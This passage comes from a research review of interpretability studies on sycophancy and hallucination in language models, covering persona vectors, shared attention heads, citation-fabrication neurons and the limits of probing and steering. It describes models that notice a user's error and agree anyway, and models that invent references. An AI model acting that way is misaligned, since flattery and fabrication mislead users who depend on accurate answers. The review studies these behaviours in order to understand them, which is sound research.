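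Researchers could test for a connection between sycophancy and hallucination by training a model on fabricated answers while adding the sycophancy vector, and on sycophantic answers while adding the hallucination vector. If adding either vector made the model less likely to acquire the other trait, that would be evidence of a connection. They would still need to compare requests that favor opposite answers to find out whether the connection affects which answers the model invents.

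Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found usable persona vectors, including one for sycophancy, after only 0.22% of OLMo 3 7B's pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant. Steering toward sycophancy became less effective at the preference-training (DPO) stage, but this doesn't show how sycophantic the model was without steering. The study didn't include hallucination.

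### The same parts, different directions

Two behaviours can also use the same parts of a model without sharing a direction. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied *attention heads*, the units that move information between words, in 12 models from five companies. Pandey ranked the heads twice, first by how much their output changed between true and false statements, then by how much it changed between users with right and wrong opinions. The two rankings shared a median of 67% of their top heads.

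Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its rate of agreement with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to help the model disagree with the user, and Pandey concludes that sycophantic models detect the error and agree anyway. The evidence that knowledge survives the silencing is weaker for Qwen3 8B, whose accuracy stayed at 50%, which is what guessing would give if half the statements were true.

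Many of the heads important for sycophancy were also important when a prompt told the model to state something false, with an overlap of 25% to 74% of the top heads in seven models. This is the closest the study comes to examining fabrication, although a model told to lie isn't filling a gap in its knowledge. When users expressed opinions on contested matters, the models used some of the same heads, but the direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors. Comparing only the directions would have missed the shared heads.

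Pandey's account fits the models that accepted false theorems they could have recognized as false. It fits the Valdorin case less well. A model that has never come across Valdorin may not register an error, because nothing it learned contradicts an invented trial.

Pandey also compared two versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model that were built on the same base model but trained differently afterwards. The newer one was about a tenth as sycophantic, but it still had the shared heads. So finding the same parts before and after training, as Gao and colleagues did with the H-neurons, doesn't show that training had no effect on the behaviour.

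### Neurons for each part of an invented reference

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for computer science references and checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI separately. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect errors in each field in Qwen 2.5 32B. The probes worked well on the fields they were trained on, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92, but were close to chance on other fields, at 0.46 to 0.59. So the model doesn't seem to have one general signal for fabrication, even within a single reference.

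The researchers next picked between 30 and 224 neurons for each field. They kept only neurons selected in more than 60% of repeated fits, which guards against some of the arbitrariness that Cavus and colleagues found in the H-neurons. The table shows how silencing a field's neurons changed the percentage of correct entries in that field.

| Field | Unchanged | That field's neurons silenced | Random neurons silenced |
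|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 |

Only titles and authors improved noticeably, each by six or seven entries out of about 100 references per condition. Quadrupling the title neurons' activity had a far larger effect, cutting correct titles to 4.7%. But it also cut correct authors to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%, which looks more like a general breakdown than control over titles.

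Chen and colleagues asked for references on a topic, with no conclusion to support, so their results don't directly show whether models fabricate to please the user. Their method could be adapted to test this. An invented study's title often reveals its result, while the year and DOI rarely favour any conclusion. If a user's hopes shape the invention, they should affect the internal activity that produces the title much more than the activity that produces the DOI.

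### From interventions to ordinary use

A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. Baez and colleagues read the model's activity at the end of a conversation, after the model had already given in or held its position, so their probes could have been detecting the words of the reply instead of whatever led to it. A probe meant to explain a fabrication should work before the model starts writing it.

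Steering and scaling show that part of a model can change its behaviour, but often at unnatural strengths. Lindsey and colleagues needed strengths well above the features' normal activity to get interesting effects, and Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may have put their models into states that don't occur in normal use. So a direction that makes a model sycophantic when researchers add it may not be what makes the model sycophantic when a user expresses a hope.

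Silencing a part can mislead in the opposite way, because large models often have other parts that can do the same job. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing the output of Pandey's shared heads with an average no longer had the expected effect, although other interventions still suggested that the heads mattered. A null result from silencing is therefore weak evidence that a part plays no role. Tracing is also limited. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

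*Activation patching*, one of the methods Pandey used, partly avoids the problem of unnatural strengths because it copies activity from one run of a model into another, at a level the model produced by itself. Researchers could run the trial of batches A and B with no results twice, once with a user who hopes A did better and once with a user who hopes B did. They could then copy the activity of one part of the model from the first run into the second. If the invented winner changed from B to A, that would suggest the part helps the user's hope influence what the model invents. Researchers could then check whether the same part matters in the base model, the SFT model and the preference-trained model, and whether its influence grows from each model to the next.
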